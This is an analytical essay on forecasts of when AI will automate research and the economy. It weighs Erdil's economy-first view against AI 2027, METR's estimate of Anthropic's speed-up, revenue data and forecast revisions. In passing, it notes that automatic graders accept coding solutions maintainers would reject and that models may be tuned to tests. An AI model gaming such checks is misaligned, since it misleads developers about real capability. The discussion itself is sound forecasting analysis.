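Simulation models depend heavily on the modeller's judgement, and AI forecasters' judgements differ widely. Two forecasts from April 2025 span most of the range. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years before AI could do all the work that people can do remotely.

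Forecasters disagree mostly about the order of events. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superhuman inside a few companies, before most of the economy has changed. Erdil thinks AI has to spread through the economy first, and that the resulting growth then leads to further progress in AI.

### The case for the economy first

Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent rate, but he expects its growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but it has doubled at most twice since then after adjusting for inflation.

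He also doubts that software progress could accelerate sharply on its own. A researcher's job is messier than writing code, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. Researchers need computing power to discover better methods, and many of the best methods work only in very large training runs, so software progress might also slow if the chip supply stopped growing. Erdil admits these arguments are not very strong. He gives a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, software progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's chip stock no more than doubles.

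Erdil, one of the best-known supporters of the economy-wide route, still finds explosive growth plausible through broad automation and reinvestment in chips and other capital. But he thinks this growth can begin only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it would not make full automation of remote work happen much sooner. He therefore expects the economy-wide route to matter mainly after AI is close to human level.

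Erdil's other argument is about the number of chips. He expects that when AI first takes over a job, it will need at least as much computation as the brain of the person it replaces. If each brain performs 10^15 operations a second, all human brains together perform about 10^25. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21, as many as four million brains.

If chip capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips would match the computing power of all human brains around 2031, so this argument allows much earlier dates than Erdil's. Limits on money would probably delay that. By the earlier estimate, the chip-only route could multiply computing power 130 to 300 times between the start of 2026 and the end of 2032, to between a sixth and two-fifths of the human total. That might still be enough to do all remote work, since many people do other jobs and nobody works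 round the clock.

In a podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, compared their forecasts of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Both expected AI to have most of its effect by doing enormous numbers of ordinary jobs, and less through brilliant AI scientists.

Erdil expects a long wait because the skills almost everyone has, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong, may be the hardest to automate. Evolution has had a long time to improve these skills, but it never selected people for chess, where computers needed about five orders of magnitude more computation, as well as better software, to go from club player to world champion. If human research ability varies anywhere near as widely, the four orders of magnitude more computation available from automating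 chip production alone might not take an AI from an average researcher to the best one.

### Other views on what sets the pace

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also doubts that AI can become superhuman at everything inside a data centre. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have little material for practising most jobs. Programmers have left a huge public record of their work, but the written record for most other jobs consists of descriptions and advice. For example, Claude can write plausible strategy tips for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

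An AI that learned far more from each example would still need some examples. Automated researchers also couldn't tell whether simulated practice had made their models better at the real job. Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular coding test. Some information doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell a product and customers react.

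Reed concludes that superhuman ability outside coding will come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves. He calls his own claims bombastic and says they are partly a guess. If he is right, AI needs to be used in many kinds of work, but it doesn't obviously need a larger economy, because today's already has plenty of hospitals, building sites and drone makers to learn from.

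In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because both change slowly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

Forethought gives weight to every route. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill say the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This agrees with Forethought's odds for the separate loops, although Forethought still expects the software loop to start first.

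### Four questions behind the disagreement

Most of the dispute comes down to four questions, and the answers favour different routes.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI research need ever more computing power? | More chips, and eventually a larger economy to pay for them | Software alone |
| Does skill at AI research carry over to other work? | Software alone, or more chips if computing is scarce | Wide deployment, so that AI can learn each kind of work |
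| Do a few tasks that still need people hold back most of the economy? | Software, or the chip-only route | The economy-wide route |
| Are most firms and governments slow to let AI take over work? | Software, or the chip-only route | The economy-wide route |

The answers also affect one another. If research needs more computing power and skill at AI research carries over to other work, automating chip production might be enough until money and electricity run short. If research doesn't need more computing power but the skill fails to carry over, AI could become superb at AI research and stay mediocre at other work, such as running a company. A much larger economy would then help only if companies also used its resources to teach AI those other skills.

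Slow adoption is a bigger problem for the economy-wide route than for the chip-only route because far more organisations would have to adopt AI. A few dozen companies make most of the equipment for AI chips, and their rich customers are asking for more. Millions of firms would have to reorganise before AI could expand construction, mining and manufacturing together, and each country has its own rules on building, safety and employment.

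### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including results from unreleased models, and on about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

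This is a serious problem for Erdil's forecast, because he did not expect software progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, which it has not done. Other forecasters were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

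The estimate could easily be too high. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been misleadingly low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than those of its competitors. Other analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also warns that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

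The tests also cover only tasks that are easy to check, where Reed would expect fast progress. A company could double its pace on these tasks without getting any better at teaching AI to manage a building site.

### How much of the extra research work turns into progress

The speed-up at Anthropic is also some evidence about whether research needs more computing power. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate rather than twice the old rate, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The question is how much extra research work that took.

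Estimates of how much more work people get done with AI vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers from that figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In informal polls in October, staff using the newest internal model estimated their own gain at around twelve times.

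Progress that is 1.7 times as fast could support either side, depending on how much more work researchers get done. If they get twice as much done, most of the extra work turns into progress, and computing power isn't holding research back much. If they get twelve times as much done, each doubling of research work has made progress only about 15% faster, so something else is holding it back badly, and a shortage of chips for experiments is an obvious candidate.

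METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and Kwa's figure is a minimum for an earlier period, so the true figure is probably between the two. Anthropic's computing power was also growing over the same period. Nobody has seen what happens when a company adds automated researchers but no chips.

### Other laboratories

Each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do as much work per day as would fill almost six eight-hour workdays, up from about half a workday at the start of 2026. Inc. Russia reports these figures from a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 30 November. The institute warns that AI could speed up AI development considerably in 2027. It says that too little computing power, too little new training data, or AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself could prevent this.

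Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and to investment in the organisation, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This supports the view that AI progress still depends heavily on chips.

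Google's leaders have described the situation differently. On 14 October, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, as therandomarchivist reports in *2027*. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, called self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. Executives have reasons to impress investors, so the measurements deserve more weight than these remarks. But the company could also have sped up between October and November.

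Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested more directly whether AI can come up with the ideas. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions alone. But the test covered only one method, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

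### Revenue, adoption and growth

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has grown tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so their combined growth rate rises even if neither company's does.

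Erdil had also pointed out that AI's revenue per chip had stayed flat since 2023, at roughly $10,000 a year per Nvidia H100 equivalent, and saw no reason for it to rise dramatically before AI automated the whole economy. If the world's chip capacity grew 3.3-fold in 2025 while revenue grew 4.7-fold, revenue per H100 equivalent rose by about 40%. At the early 2026 rate, it would more than double in a year. The comparison is rough because these companies use only some of the world's chips, and their share may have grown.

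Nvidia's revenue, the trend Erdil trusts most, doesn't yet show who is right. Buyers spent about $100 billion on its chips in 2024. If spending doubled every year, it would reach $200 billion in 2025. If the yearly rate instead rose by $20 billion each quarter, the straight-line pattern Erdil saw in the data, it would reach about $180 billion. Actual spending in 2025 was around $200 billion, too close to both projections to tell which is right. By 2030 the two paths would differ by more than a factor of ten.

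Firms outside the AI industry have moved much more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no larger a share than before.

Some consumer products have disappointed too. *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (Observer, 2026) reports that Walmart got poor results from OpenAI's shopping service but did better with an assistant inside its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. The article predicts that even if AI stopped improving now, companies and labour markets would take more than a decade to absorb existing systems. That supports Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, at least on the pace of adoption.

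Economic growth hasn't accelerated either. The American economy still grows at roughly 2% a year, and the tests that Trammell and Korinek updated to 2025 found no sign that machines were starting to drive growth by themselves. Spending on AI has soared because investors have moved money into it, not because the world has become richer, so the economic loop isn't yet visible outside the AI companies.

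None of this contradicts Erdil's forecast, which put fast growth decades away, or *AI 2027*, in which the economy changes late. Slow economic growth is mainly evidence against the idea that growth is already helping to bring about human-level AI.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, it put full coding automation three to five years later than *AI 2027* had. It acknowledged that this shift came more from changes to its model than from new evidence. In February 2026, it judged that AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By spring, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

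The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's report. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. The team now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. AI that capable would be above human level as defined here, but not clearly superhuman. If METR's estimates are right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the original scenario.

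In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 a little below half, and thinks people who made big changes after METR's report should have made them months earlier. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff speeds* argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

These new forecasts rely heavily on the same report about one company, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's speed-up turned out to be 1.3 times, many of them would presumably move back.

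Erdil has shortened his forecasts too. In a debate in November 2023, he expected AI to need about 40 years to do every job people could do remotely. He said 30 years in the podcast with Barnett and 20 in the April 2025 essay. He said he had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics and, more importantly, about revenue. In 2023 he had thought a leading AI company might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year ten years later.

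In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd calculates that the companies passed that level by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

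This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will soon slow down, but a weaker reason to expect an economic explosion. The forecasts Todd scored were largely about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn, and forecasters who were right about those things could still be wrong about how fast robots will build power stations.

### A fast start that could stall

So far, software has improved much faster than the economy has grown. *AI 2027* predicts this for the current stage, and Forethought's rapid and bumpy scenarios also start this way. But the same pattern would appear if software were to hit a limit in a few years, after which further AI progress required more chips and a larger economy.

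A rough calculation shows when such a stall might come. Suppose the whole field's pace of progress doubled, as Anthropic's has. If ability keeps rising in step with each tenfold increase in effective compute, effective compute would have to grow about a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold. Chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, so software would have to supply the other factor of 30, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, Forethought's range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude for software would last six to ten years. If GATE's default limit of four is right, software gains would end in less than three years.

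Spending on the chip-only route could reach its ceiling in three to six years. The two slowdowns might therefore come close together, around 2030, after which AI would depend much more on growth in the rest of the economy. But the slowdowns would matter far less if AI were already superhuman by then, which the AI Futures Project now thinks could well happen. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next twelve months, although it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

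The clearest test would be a period in which AI companies' computing power stops growing quickly. If progress kept its pace, software could improve without many more chips, and both hardware routes would matter less. If progress slowed in proportion, Erdil would be right about experiments even though he was wrong about how soon research would speed up. A shortage of electricity or money could create these conditions. A company could also run a small version of the test by giving one group of automated researchers a fixed number of chips for a year and another group a growing number.

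Reed's argument needs a different test. Researchers could pick several kinds of work that are hard to grade automatically, some that firms have already given to AI and some that they haven't, and have people who do the work judge how quickly new models improve at each. If models improved about equally in both groups, AI could probably learn most jobs without spreading through the economy first. If they improved only at work that firms had already given to AI, even a very fast software loop would have to wait for firms across the economy to adopt AI.
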